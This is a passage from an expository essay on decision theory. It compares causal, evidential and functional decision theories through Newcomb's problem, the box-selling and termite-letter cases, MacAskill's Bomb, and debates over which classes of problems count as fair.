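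| Make the machine pay $1,000,000 for either button | He can press M, but he can't press M without getting $1,000,000 |

In the last case there is no election. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing extra, so this is a Newcomb problem in which M corresponds to taking one box. Jones could press M, and he could not press M without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to win it. If he presses O and leaves with $1,000, he can't use the opportunity defence.

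A two-boxer can answer that opportunities depend on what would have happened if Jones had chosen differently with the past unchanged. The pattern didn't occur, so Black had not arranged any payment, and pressing M would have left Jones with nothing. Ahmed accepts that Jones had no opportunity to win the million in this sense. But in the same sense, Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the first case, since Black was not in fact interfering. Ahmed concludes that nobody can consistently accept both the usual verdict on that case and the opportunity defence.

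Giving up the usual verdict is a real loss for philosophers who rely on it in debates about free will, but a causal decision theorist has no reason within decision theory to keep it. Ahmed therefore also asks whether lacking an opportunity in the two-boxer's sense is a good excuse. He borrows a case from MacAskill in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both. Two-boxers will feel inclined to blame that person too, but they can say that the inclination comes from imagining that the choice decides whether the children live.

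Ahmed extends the argument to imperfect predictors by comparing two locked rooms. A prisoner who doesn't know the combination of a lock with 100 million settings could get out by luck, but he has no more real opportunity to leave than a prisoner behind a padlock. The comparison works for a nearly infallible chip but is less convincing for a predictor who misreads one person in a hundred.

### When no option always wins

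In Newcomb's problem, the opportunity defence gives a clear result because two-boxing pays more whatever the opaque box contains. In problems where the option that pays more depends on what the predictor did, it is unclear how to equalise people's opportunities. Gallow (2019) explores this difficulty in *Riches and Rationality* through a dialogue between Chloe, a two-boxer, and Erica, a one-boxer.

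Chloe first suggests that each person should face the mix of situations that the person being judged would usually face. Among the mostly empty boxes that two-boxers get, two-boxing does better than one-boxing, so two-boxers have nothing to regret. Erica then describes a game with a black door and a white door. The predictor, who is right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open. Players who open the black door average $20, but they would have averaged $80 with the white door. The same is true the other way round, so both choices are wrong by Chloe's standard.

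Chloe tries judging strategies instead of single choices, and proposes opening each door half the time. She calculates that this would average $50, which no other strategy could beat if the predictor's guesses were also split evenly. But her calculation assumes that nobody can predict her. The predictor can usually tell which door she will open on each occasion, so she would average $20.

She then makes that assumption openly, arguing that her rivals would be unpredictable too if they faced her mix of situations. Several established versions of CDT evaluate strategies this way. Erica responds with a problem involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is 90% reliable, expects the player to take Y, and is empty otherwise. Chloe's method leads her to take X seven times in eight. Against the real predictor she averages $11.25, while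 Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe could also have taken the $20 every time, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain her lower winnings.

Chloe stops trying to put everyone in the same situation and instead compares how much each choice adds, relative to the alternative, in the situations usually faced by the people who make it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $10,000, so two-boxing adds $10,000 and one-boxing gives up $10,000. Choosing either door gives up $60, so both are permissible. Choosing envelope X gives up $10 on average, since it brings $10 when Y would have brought $20. Choosing envelope Y gives up $70, since it brings $20 when X would have averaged $90. Chloe concludes that she should take X every time, even though Erica will end up twice as rich.

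This is the reasoning behind the version of CDT that does so well in Weatherson's game. It gives Chloe a consistent standard, but under that standard being predictably poorer is no longer a sign of choosing badly. Anyone who finds it obvious that she should take the $20 will count this against the standard.

### Deadlock

The philosopher Adam Bales explains why the argument from wealth can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Both sides could accept his starting principle that we can judge people's rationality by comparing their winnings only if their circumstances are alike except for their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. If making a difference means causing, the contents of the opaque box have to match, and the argument from wealth fails. The argument can go ahead if making a difference also covers what a choice is evidence for, because the contents may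 then vary. But the underlying disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists is about which meaning to use.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break this deadlock with a game in which a perfect predictor fills three crates. They argue that CDT leads a self-aware agent to pick crate C and get nothing, while people who pick crate A get $1,000,000. When the predictor expects C, it leaves all three crates empty, so picking C does no better than picking A even with the contents held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does better than one-boxing on that comparison, and Hare and Hedden think this difference breaks the deadlock. Bales replies that picking C also does no worse than picking A with the contents held fixed. One must already have rejected the causal comparison to count the choice of C as a mistake.

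Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion and applies it to his own side. He would compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, while Ahmed would compare people with the same information. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his choice without begging the question, and says that Ahmed and the supporters of FDT can't justify theirs either. (The tests on payoff mechanisms face a similar charge of partisanship.)

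Intuitions about particular cases may not help much. Elga (2019), in *Newcomb University*, presents two professors in a short play. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet scans his brain beforehand, and if it predicts that he will touch it, it gives him a worse shock if he holds back. Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor one painful shock, because a machine gave the visitor twenty the week before if it predicted that Evidentia would refrain. The visitor thinks both professors are mad. The two decisions have the same structure, so anyone who condemns Causey for touching the outlet should approve of Evidentia's shock. Elga suspects that incidental details distort our judgment of at least one case, and argues that defenders of either theory need to explain why the intuitions against it are mistaken.

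## Losses an agent could have avoided by walking away

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem usually gains $1,000. That is less than a one-boxer usually gains, but it isn't a loss. She would also never pay more than $1,000 to play, because she expects the opaque box to be empty. She would be harder to excuse if she paid to play a game that lost her money on average, when she could have declined for free. This suggests a stricter test, which a decision theory fails if it leads its followers into **voluntary loss**, an expected loss that they could have avoided by declining.

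Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, explain why a test for voluntary losses is harder to rig than a comparison of wealth. Anyone can make followers of theory X poorer than followers of theory Y by paying people for using Y, but those payments take nothing from followers of X. A fine on everyone who uses X would make them lose money, but they couldn't decline it. To make them lose money when they can decline without losing anything, someone has to find an offer that X recommends accepting, and there is no general way to construct one for every theory. Voluntary losses also matter more in practice, because a person who can profit from followers of a theory has a reason to look for them, while hardly anyone will ever meet Newcomb's predictor.

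### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer's own example targets CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this, cares only about his average winnings, and has no way of choosing that she can't predict, such as flipping a coin.

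If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25% chance that the seller failed to predict his choice and the box contains $3. He therefore gets back $0.75 on average for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. Followers of EDT and FDT decline and lose nothing.

A CDT buyer values each box using his beliefs about what the seller has already predicted. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would take the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted neither. The first box contains $3 if she predicted the second box or neither, so he thinks it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. For the second box, the probability is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50 to him, which is $0.50 more than it costs. For example, if he thinks it 60% likely that she predicted the first box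 and 40% likely that she predicted the second, he values the second at $1.80 and buys it.

Buying a box is a sign that the seller predicted the buyer would choose it. Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box is worth only $0.75 on average, and he wishes he had bought the other one.

The offer is decision-determined if the seller is equally accurate for all procedures. She doesn't need to be very accurate to make money. With $3 in the boxes, she profits if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. With $2.02 instead, she earns about a cent per sale if she is right 51% of the time and the buyer always takes one of the boxes. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost.

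### A certain loss

A causal decision theorist might object that an "average loss" assumes a particular way of calculating averages, and the theories disagree about how to do that. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

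On Monday, a CDT buyer treats his Tuesday choice as something to predict. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25 and pays $0.20 to avoid this. He could have refused both offers and kept his money. The fault lies in his Tuesday reasoning, since a follower of EDT who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

CDT followers also change their minds in Newcomb's problem. They would commit beforehand to taking one box, but then take both. There, losing their influence over the contents explains the change, but they lose no similar influence between Monday and Tuesday.

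Even so, a sure loss over two choices may not prove that either choice was irrational. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, rejects CDT but adapts an example from Ahmed in which he finds a sure loss excusable. A player faces a Newcomb's problem with $10 in the transparent box and either $50 or a $50 debt in the opaque one. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. She can risk $75 to win $25 if it was right, or risk $25 to win $75 if it was wrong. Taking one box and betting against the predictor guarantees a gain of $25. A CDT follower who starts out thinking the debt as likely as the prize takes both boxes and bets on the predictor, which guarantees a loss of $15. Spencer thinks both choices are reasonable. By the time she bets, her first choice has given her evidence about the opaque box, so her earlier and later selves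 are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

That excuse does not apply to his case against CDT. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor puts the $100 in whichever box it expects the player not to take, or $50 in each if it expects her to take the envelope. CDT always values at least one box at $50 or more, so its followers take a box instead of the envelope and usually get nothing. If they are offered $35 not to play, followers who know how they would choose accept it. Yet their earlier and later selves agree that every plan for playing is better than $35.

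The Monday offer has the same feature. By the buyer's own estimate, refusing to pay and then buying the better box is worth at least $0.50, and refusing both offers is worth zero. He still pays $0.20, because on Monday he can choose whether to pay but not what he will do on Tuesday.

### Replies for CDT

One reply is that a rational buyer would make himself unpredictable. If he tossed a coin to choose between the boxes and the seller couldn't foresee the result, he would gain at least $0.50 on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never better than choosing the box he thinks is more likely to be full, so CDT doesn't require him to toss. A seller who can see him toss the coin could also empty both boxes. And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has read its code can predict its choice.

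A better reply is that CDT, properly understood, doesn't recommend buying. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer relies on the probabilities he had before deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a choice must still have the highest expected utility when the agent makes it. As the buyer leans towards one box, the other looks better, and if he leans towards declining, both look full. So he should stay undecided and let something other than reasoning break the tie. If the seller can't foresee how the tie will break, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than EDT followers, who decline.

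If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than buying, but could also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here. Paying the $0.20 would then be a sensible precaution for someone who knew he was inclined to buy a box. This defends CDT against the charge of recommending a loss, but it may leave a predictable buyer without advice. Other causal theorists needn't accept Schwarz's version. Weatherson finds four different verdicts on unstable choices among philosophers who all favour two-boxing.

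One repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves consider is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would save the $0.20, but he would still buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. Another is for him to consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. He would then decline to buy a box, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

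Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in cases like Spencer's, CDT recommends the risky option only to risk-neutral people. A risk-averse buyer could decline the boxes for the same reason. But he might think he has an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. To decline that bet, he would have to dislike losing $1 more than he would like gaining $2, which is a lot of caution for such a small stake.

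The opportunity defence can still apply even when declining seems free. Schwarz discusses a game of Gallow's in which a player takes one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next and a $100 debt in the one after that. If she expects to keep her box, the next one holds $100. If she expects to swap, her own box holds the debt and the next holds nothing. Swapping seems to gain her $100 either way, so a CDT follower pays the $60 and ends up $60 poorer. An EDT follower keeps her box and breaks even.

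Schwarz answers that the predictor treats the two players differently. They may start by taking the same box, but the CDT follower's contains a $100 debt and the EDT follower's contains nothing. Keeping her box would have cost the CDT follower $100, whereas the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example can decline for free, whatever the boxes contain.

### Death in Damascus and the coin

The traveller in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) cannot walk away from Death, but she can still waste money on him or refuse cheap help. She values her life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free. Death has already perfectly predicted which city she will choose and will be waiting there. In a version due to Ahmed, someone offers to sell her a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. She will certainly die without the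 coin, but if she buys it and tosses it to choose a city, she has a 50% chance of survival, for an expected value of $499 after paying for the coin.

Under CDT, she should not buy the coin. If q is her probability that Death is in Damascus, staying there is worth $1,000 × (1 − q) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × q. One of these is at least $500, so the coin always looks at least $1 worse than one of the cities. She turns it down even though she knows that she will die in whichever city she chooses.

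In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, life is worth $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under one well-known form of CDT, the traveller deliberates until both cities look equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% likely to stay in Damascus. She therefore spends $1,000 on a pointless journey almost half the time.

Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, replies that the result depends on what Death can predict. If Death can't foresee how an undecided traveller will break the tie, she survives half the time without paying for a coin, and so does better than an EDT follower who buys one. The case is a problem for CDT only if Death can foresee how she breaks the tie but not how the coin lands. Schwarz thinks no choice is stable in that case, though buying the coin is the least bad. He also doubts that buying it is as obviously right as it seems. If the price were the traveller's arms,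 and she were confident that she was about to pay it, she would have reason to think that she had a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact if she went straight to Aleppo. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, goes further and argues that causal theorists can accept CDT's refusal of the coin, because the intuition against refusing weakens once someone explains how Death makes his predictions.

### A letter about termites

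EDT followers decline the two boxes and buy the coin, but other offers can make them lose money. Levinstein and Soares give a variant of the scandal message sent to the stock-trading system. A homeowner is rumoured to have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and the honest predictor writes to ask her for $1,000. As before, the predictor sends the letter only if the rumour is false and she would pay, or the rumour is true and she would refuse.

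EDT again recommends paying, although people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse. If one house in a hundred is infested, those who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, and those who would pay lose $10,990. The extra $990 goes to the letter-writer, who can collect it from any EDT follower whose behavior he can predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge, which can help an EDT follower in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help here. Even if the homeowner knows her own mind perfectly, including that she is going to pay, paying is still the rational choice under EDT.

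An evidentialist can reply that, among people who receive the letter, all those who pay have sound houses and all those who refuse have termites. Those who pay are therefore $999,000 better off. But if a recipient who pays had refused instead, she would have kept her $1,000 and still had no termites, unless refusing somehow changed the past state of her house.

### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT is in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. It left a note explaining that it predicted she would take Right, so it put the bomb in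 Left. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never face another predictor.

Under FDT, she should take Left. If her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb and no fee. MacAskill considers this recommendation worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. It breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome must choose the best one. She can't decline for free, but if we gave her $100 beforehand, taking Right would leave her where she started.

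In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski defends FDT by considering everyone who might face the problem. People who would take Left even after seeing the bomb almost never see one, while people who would take Right always pay $100. If eight billion people who would take Left each faced the problem once a day, one of them would burn about every 340 billion years. Taking Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then complains that it was a bad bet.

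The comparison is fair to the policy, but this agent can still take Right, whereas a gambler can't take back a bet after seeing the dice. MacAskill also objects that if choices were judged by prior expectations, you should order the sandwich you expected to like even after tasting both and preferring the other. Demski answers that the best policy in advance is to order whichever you turn out to prefer, so an agent following FDT would do that. Such an agent forgoes the obvious use of new information only when a predictor has responded to how the agent would use it.

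Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left for free, so a real bomb means the predictor made a mistake, and FDT can recommend Right. If it did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. FDT's advice to take Left and burn then applies, though perhaps only if she cares about her copies. An agent who cares only about what happens to herself would still take Right, because if she is the simulation, she loses nothing by either choice.

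Nobody can profit from an FDT follower in this way, because the loss happens only when the predictor errs, and nobody can arrange the error. If a predictor deliberately planted bombs for people who would take Left, that would be a different problem, and FDT would recommend Right. The seller and the letter-writer, however, can repeat their offers as often as they like.

### Could they have declined?

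Whether these agents lost anything by their choices depends on whom, or what, we compare them with:

| Compare the agent with | CDT follower who buys a box | EDT follower who pays for the letter | FDT follower who takes the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had the same information and chose differently | Worse off | Better off | Worse off |
| People who came to the problem with a different policy | Worse off | Worse off | Better off |
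| Herself, had she chosen differently with the past unchanged | Worse off | Worse off | Worse off |

The entries are averages, and the second row covers everyone who might have received a letter or found a bomb. EDT followers do better in the first row and FDT followers in the second, which are the comparisons relevant under their respective theories. Someone who cites the letter against EDT or Bomb against FDT has already rejected one of those comparisons.

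The third row compares buying with declining while the boxes' contents stay the same. Causal theorists favour this comparison and use it to defend their choice in Newcomb's problem. Even here, the CDT buyer ends up $0.25 poorer on average than if they had declined. As a criticism of CDT, the two-box offer therefore depends less on a rival theory than the other cases do.

A causal theorist can say that declining is also a mistake. When someone is going to decline, the seller usually predicts it and puts $3 in each box, so the person who walks away could have made $2 by buying either one. By the causal comparison, whatever the buyer does, another choice would probably have been better. This supports Schwarz's view that no choice here is stable, but it isn't a reason to buy a box.

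## Whether the fairness test already assumes a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and her outcome depends only on her behaviour in it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If an outcome depends on her behaviour whenever her behaviour is evidence for it, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT. A causal theorist will say that an outcome depends on her behaviour only if her behaviour brings it about. Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because her winnings also depend on the contents of the opaque box, which she doesn't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT followers do best in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT and knows of no neutral criterion that would select it.

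### Three meanings of "depends"

The objection is easier to assess with the three theories written in the same form. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sorts them by how they compute expected utility. For an option *a*, with the sums running over possible outcomes *o*:

- **Evidential** theories condition on the act: V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*).
- **Causal** theories intervene on the act in a causal model: V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) U(*o*). Here "do" means that the act changes and nothing else changes except its effects.
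- **Functional** theories intervene in a model that also contains logical links: V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*D* = *a*)) U(*o*), where *D* is the output of the agent's decision function. The output of a predictor's copy of that function changes too.

Each decision theory has a class of problems in which, among a large crowd of contestants with accurate beliefs, the average winnings of those who choose an option equal the value the theory computes for that option.

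The averages equal the causal values if everything the contestants' acts don't affect is the same for all of them, or has the same distribution whatever they choose. Action-determined problems meet this condition when everyone plays in the same world. The averages equal the evidential values if the contestants have the same information, since P(*o* | *a*) is then how often *o* happens to people with that information who choose *a*. They equal the functional values if a single rule links the outputs of the contestants' decision functions to their payoffs, and everything else has the same distribution. Such problems are decision-determined, or policy-determined if the function outputs a whole policy.

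Each theory is best on its own class of problems almost by definition. It picks the option with the highest value, and on that class an option's value is its average winnings, so no other choice can average more. Gloria's proof is the functional version of this argument.

| Meaning of "depends" | What contestants must share | Newcomb's problem | Lesion that determines who smokes | Best on this class |
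|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whatever their acts don't affect | Unfair | Unfair | CDT |
| Evidential | Their information | Fair, one-boxers $979,000 ahead | Fair, abstainers $979,000 ahead | EDT |
| Subjunctive | The rule from decision functions to payoffs | Fair, one-boxers $979,000 ahead | Unfair | FDT |

The lesion column shows why Schwarz expects EDT to beat FDT on the evidential reading. FDT followers smoke, and when the lesion determines who smokes, smokers are far poorer on average. FDT's defenders reply that the lesion made the smokers poorer, not their choice to smoke. This reply is reasonable, but two-boxers make the same argument about the empty box in Newcomb's problem.

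Yudkowsky had already noticed part of this pattern in 2010. He calls action-determined problems "the lock into which causal decision theory fits as key", and says that no agent can beat a causal one on them. His explanation is that agents do best when they consider everything their choice determines. He imagines a man called Randy who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. Pressing orange also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit that Randy would otherwise receive. If he leaves the deposit out of his calculation, he presses orange and ends up $991,000 poorer than if he had pressed brown. Yudkowsky thinks a two-boxer makes a similar omission, because her decision determines the prediction but she doesn't let that fact influence her.

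Everyone agrees that Randy is making a mistake, but in his case the orange button causes the loss of the deposit. A causal theorist will deny that taking both boxes "determines" the prediction in any sense that should matter to her.

Ordinary English doesn't settle the question either. Schwarz asks what would happen in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem if you took only the larger box, supposing it is an ordinary, empty box. The natural answer is that you would get nothing. He allows that, with a very reliable predictor, people can also take the question to be about what the predictor would have done if you were going to take one box. On that reading, you would get a million dollars. So a causal theorist and an FDT follower can both say that payoffs should depend on what the agent would do, but mean different things by it.

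There may be more than three classes to choose from. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* also divides each kind of theory into "updateful" and "updateless" versions, which gives six theories. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy using the beliefs she had before she observed anything. The updateless evidential theory seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. If so, the policy-determined class gives even readers who accept it as the right test little reason to prefer FDT to the updateless evidential theory.

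### Is a larger class a better test?

One way to break the tie is to note that action-determined problems are a subset of decision-determined ones. Yudkowsky argues that Gloria does as well as a causal agent on action-determined problems and can do better on the other decision-determined ones. Taking predictions into account does not hurt her when there are no predictors. CDT's defenders also cannot say that they never meant the theory to apply outside action-determined problems, since it gives a definite answer in Newcomb's problem.

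Disagreement over how to score the additional problems weakens this argument. In Newcomb's problem, Gloria wins more on average than the causal agent, but if we compare them in front of boxes with the same contents, the causal agent gets $1,000 more every time. A causal theorist can therefore accept that the larger class of problems contains the smaller one and still deny that Gloria does better on the additional problems.

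A class's size also isn't enough to justify using it as the test. The class of all problems is larger still, but it includes the alphabetical predictor and Omicron's sledgehammer, and no theory is best on all of it. An evidentialist could also argue from size. EDT matches CDT when acts carry no information about anything they don't cause, and the evidential comparison extends to almost any mechanism, because it requires only that the contestants know the same things. It covers the lesion that determines who smokes, which is outside the policy-determined class, and people looking at two full transparent boxes. In the transparent-box case, people who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000, while FDT followers leave with $1,000,000.

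A better reason to stop at policy-determined problems is that they are the largest class in which we can credit or blame an agent's policy for how she does. Every difference in expected payoff within this class comes from a difference in policy, whereas outside it two agents with the same policy can get different payoffs. But this is a reason to use the class for testing *policies*. To test a single act in a given situation, we would want differences in payoff to come from the act, which takes us back to the causal theorist's comparison.

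In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski offers a principle that might justify starting with policies. He says nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they deal with that whole process. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the process includes the prediction, so we have to count the two-boxers who never see a full box.

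Schwarz prefers the opposite test. In a 2019 comment on his own post, he suggests comparing how well the theories do in many different situations, regardless of how anyone came to face them. His test would start with someone already looking at a full box. He adds that he can't prove it is more adequate. One advantage of Demski's principle is that it forces people to say how often a situation arises and for whom. But a causal theorist can specify all of that and still evaluate only the last step.

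### Predictors in real life

A causal theorist might say that decision-making exists to choose acts for their effects, and that a predictor who responds to it in some other way is like someone who pays people to believe the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the driver has ordinary selfish reasons to care about future payment. He imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. People can guess each other's choices a little better than chance, and Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to make the issue practical. When someone divides money among several strategies, even a slight error in expected utility will slightly change the best amount to put into each. He grants that we may call an invented problem unfair, but he sees no use in making that objection to real life.

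Reputation explains some of this without any departure from CDT. If taking one box today makes the predictor more likely to fill tomorrow's box, a causal agent has an ordinary reason to do it. Yudkowsky argues that reputation can't explain all of it. Suppose there are five rounds. In the fifth, a causal agent has no reputation left to protect, so she takes both boxes. A clever predictor foresees this and leaves that box empty whatever she did before. She therefore has no reason to hold back in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

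However, it is awkward to defend FDT by appealing to real predictors. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that a predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might go by nationality. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, so its followers would do no better than CDT's. Neal, who wants Newcomb's problem to be something a person could build, reaches a similar conclusion. If the one-boxers' wealth counts against CDT in his version, it counts equally against FDT.

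Some FDT sympathisers accept a version of this. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay from July 2026, proposes that an agent should begin with CDT and depart from it only when she can find and check a useful match between her own decision process and something in the world. She takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality. She usually takes both if the predictor is a human with a good gut sense for people, and he usually predicts it. She takes one box if the predictor can simulate her. This rule seems sensible, but under it, evidence that people can read faces doesn't by itself show that FDT's class is the realistic one.

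Schwarz has a different answer to the realism argument. He agrees that situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma come up a lot, and that evolution might have favoured people who refuse to pay and who cooperate. But changing what people care about would have the same result. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get a year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, their sentences total two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. So a CDT follower who cares about her twin this much has reason to stay silent.

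This explains how CDT followers could do well in a world full of people who predict each other. It doesn't help a selfish CDT follower, the kind FDT's defenders are talking about, and they can fairly say that Schwarz has changed the payoffs. His point still limits what we can infer from real life, because people who predict each other may succeed because of kindness or pride, whatever decision theory they follow.

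### Who is begging the question?

Yudkowsky and Soares reconstruct an argument for the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. It starts from the smoking lesion problem, where giving up smoking is irrational because it can't remove the lesion. By the same reasoning, taking one box is irrational because it can't put money in a box after the predictor has left.

Yudkowsky and Soares use CDT itself to argue that the cases are not alike. Suppose someone offers a CDT follower two binding pledges, one to take one box, made before the prediction, and one not to smoke, made before the cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first and refuse the second. They conclude that the predictor differs from the lesion in a way that matters to decisions. If the analogy doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational, then anyone who objects that "it rewards irrationality" is assuming the point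 in dispute.

A causal theorist can explain the difference that the pledges show between the problems. An early pledge causes a favourable prediction, whereas a pledge can't cause a healthy artery. Once the predictor has gone, taking one box has no more effect on the money than giving up smoking has on the lesion. The analogy therefore still holds for someone who hasn't signed a pledge.

Even so, the countercharge succeeds against anyone who uses "it rewards irrationality" as a premise rather than as a conclusion drawn from an independent case for CDT. Schwarz says that decision theorists have general arguments of this kind. The best known are representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on rational preference. He asks which of CDT's constraints Yudkowsky and Soares reject. They claim that one such theorem, which Joyce proved for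 CDT, carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities, while FDT agents must suppose mathematical falsehoods.

The same charge applies to the slogan that the predictor punishes two-boxers and not rational agents. The predictor does punish two-boxers, but if two-boxers are the rational agents, it punishes rational agents too.

Gibbard and Harper have a stronger argument against evidentialists, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Subjects open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million people tested, 10,000 have found a million dollars, and 9,900 of those left the thousand behind. By the standards of both CDT and EDT, they should have taken the thousand once they could see the million. An evidentialist therefore has to admit that almost all of these millionaires acted irrationally, so she can't treat the one-boxers'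 wealth in the original problem as proof that they were rational. An FDT follower escapes this argument by denying that the 9,900 made a mistake, but this commits her to the policy-based reasoning that leads to taking the box with a visible bomb.

### The box that is already full or empty

Causal theorists often explain their complaint by saying that the box's contents are fixed, so they are part of the agent's situation rather than her choice. Yudkowsky grants that there is "a scent of justice" in holding people accountable only for what they have actually done. On his account, a causal agent treats the predictor's knowledge of her choice like a gene, as part of a background that happens to favour some people over others.

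But the complaint that the contents are "fixed" has to mean that they don't causally depend on the choice, not just that they are in the past, and an FDT follower already accepts that they don't depend on it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a predictor who acts late. Suppose he scans the agent on Monday, she chooses on Tuesday, and on Wednesday he makes his prediction from that scan and fills the box without checking what she did. The box hasn't been filled when she chooses, but CDT still recommends taking both, because her choice doesn't affect the scan or what he will calculate from it.

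Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that worries about control can't decide between the theories. In a deterministic world, they say, a CDT follower can physically perform only one act, and she deliberates by imagining that she performs others. An FDT follower deliberates by imagining that a function gives an output it doesn't give. In their view, any principled reason to say that the FDT follower can't control the function would also show that a deterministic CDT follower can't control her act.

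Schwarz doesn't accept the parallel. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that her decision function returns "one box". That isn't impossible, and the established versions of CDT don't require an agent to suppose anything that is. This seems right for ordinary people, for whom a different answer could just mean that they had thought differently. It is less clear for an agent who knows exactly which program she runs and what its inputs are. If she could also work out its answer in advance, supposing a different act would be as strange for CDT as for FDT.

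### The same dispute in 2026

The charge reappeared in July 2026 in the forum comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*. The essay counts a problem as fair only if the predictor can simulate what the agent does but can't see her decision theory. One commenter objects that Newcomb's problem is "clearly unfair" on other reasonable definitions. The commenter argues that the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option in their situation and that, because "useful" is a causal term, it specifically punishes agents who choose by causal expected utility.

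That inference is too strong, because someone who takes both boxes out of habit also loses the million. But it is true, as a narrower complaint, that the predictor penalises the act with the best effects.

Another participant replies that it doesn't matter whether we call the problem fair. They argue that if FDT gives better decisions in a larger class of problems, that is a win, and that everyone can agree that getting more money or not dying in a desert is better. The objector asks whether these are supposed to be outcomes of a decision in one situation or of generally running some algorithm. If "better" means higher expected utility, every theory is best by its own standard.

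Another commenter, with a background in economics, also matches evidential, causal and logical dependence to three classes of fair problem, but says that none of them makes Newcomb's problem inherently unfair. The apparent disagreement with the objector comes from their different definitions. The commenter counts a problem as causally fair if its outcomes depend causally on the choice. Newcomb's problem qualifies because taking the second box adds $1,000. It would fail only if the definition also required that outcomes depend causally on nothing else that varies between contestants.

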